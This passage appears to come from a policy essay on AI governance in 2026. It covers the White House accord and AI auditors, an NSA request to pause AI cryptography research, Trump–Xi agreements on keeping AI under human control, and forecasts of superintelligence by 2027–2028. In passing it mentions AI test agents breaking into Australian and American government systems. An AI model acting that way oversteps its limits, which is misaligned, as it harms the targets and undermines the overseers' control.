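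Auditors could have helped at OpenAI, where executives had overruled worried employees, but only if the auditors could see models in testing and report problems to someone outside the company. The accord creates no government penalty for ignoring auditors. California may do more to make audits credible. On September 9, its governor signed two bills under which the state will certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

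The White House was responding to the agent incidents, so fear of the technology was part of its motive, but competition influenced its choice of response more than fear did. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Trump saw American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

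Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies now have to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order contains no policy on superintelligence, and neither fear of China nor fear of AI explains the change of name. But because the new term covers even routine software, such as a program that sorts passport applications, it has made later official statements about AI harder to interpret.

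### December: the code-breakers ask for a pause

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but had told officials that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

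The New York Times had reported two days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause, but it confirmed that the companies had restricted access to their findings (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

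On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial leaves some doubt about what the agency asked for, because it could have requested a pause in one narrow field without trying to slow AI in general.

Official warnings on December 2 had also been confusing. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes both. The two notices may have described different time periods, but neither identified the affected systems.

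VandeHei attributes the request to the NSA's alarm at the research itself and to intelligence officials' fear that China would steal it. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may have had another reason to keep any new method to itself.

Whether a pause helps depends on how quickly China could find the same weaknesses alone. Suppose an American bank will finish moving to newer encryption, which uses different mathematics, in June 2027. If a laboratory completes an attack in January and Chinese spies copy it in March, the bank is exposed for three months. If the laboratory pauses and China needs until 2029 to find the attack alone, the bank will have moved in time, although spies who have stored its old messages might then be able to read them. If China would have found the attack in February anyway, the pause achieves nothing and may leave the bank without a warning.

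Anthropic and OpenAI emphasized that other countries also have research laboratories. They said they would move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years early. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that discoveries won't necessarily stay in one country or a few laboratories. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing research.

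If the reports are right, the NSA preferred a delay to being first. American intelligence officials apparently feared that reaching a dangerous capability would also bring China closer to it, much as American models can help Chinese developers improve their own through distillation. Supporters of racing, by contrast, usually assume that the United States gains by reaching such a capability before China does.

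VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, the June order's promise not to require licenses has had little practical effect, and companies and the public cannot learn from the government's secret decisions. Still, VandeHei thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly.

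### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. When Xi visited the White House on September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which reporters took as opposition to new limits. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

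After that summit the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American test agent broke into a Chinese power company, as others had broken into Australian and American government systems, Beijing might think it was under attack. A quick message from Washington through the channel could prevent a dangerous response, provided the American company had noticed what its agent was doing.

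At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. China again said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). These statements are compatible but describe different things. Guardrails limit what an AI system may do, but human control need not, since a surveillance system that tracks dissidents can be completely under human control.

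Bessent announced the most specific result orally, telling CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

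Bessent's wording is ambiguous. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. "SI" is also Washington's new name for AI in general, so a Chinese official might wonder whether the promise covered every automated weapon or only future superintelligence. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it.

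The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima agreement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is much easier to deny later than the Lima agreement, which the White House put in writing. Both governments said they were responding to dangers in the technology. Neither stopped competing, and the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

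Hawks had little to object to in the summit's outcome. Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that arms control would restrain only American companies hardly applies to a spoken promise about military decisions. The day before the summit, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended new restrictions on Chinese models and on chip exports, and nothing agreed in Shenzhen prevented them.

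Advocates of arms control wanted much more. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), Zoë Baird, a former senior adviser to the commerce secretary, called in October for agreements with China, which she said had its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. She also wanted embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately, and a commission like the one Kissinger and Allison had proposed in 2023. Its first report would be due within six months, in time for the new Congress to act in spring.

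### Forecasts for both sides

By November, even that schedule looked slow. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All the update's forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

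Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The independent evaluator METR had published a detailed study of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. One company's progress is limited evidence for a forecast about the whole field. The finding is also awkward for Amodei, who had called for slower progress in September, although some of the October gains probably came from earlier work.

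Both sides were arguing from predictions of near-term AGI long before these forecasts came out. Leopold Aschenbrenner and SCSP had used such predictions to argue for an American lead. On the other side, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

The November forecasts strengthen each argument. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a three-month lead could grow quickly, and chips sold to China now could be in use at the decisive moment. This supports the hawks, especially those who want tighter export controls. It also supports a slowdown, because little time would remain to solve control problems that had already appeared on government websites.

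Short forecasts also make an agreement harder to keep, because inspectors would have far less time to catch cheating before 2027 than before 2031. They could also make an attack more likely if leaders who believe them come to expect the sudden and lasting shift in power that worried Burdette and Demelash. However, the AI Futures Project's date for automated AI research assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so its accuracy depends partly on what Washington and Beijing decide.
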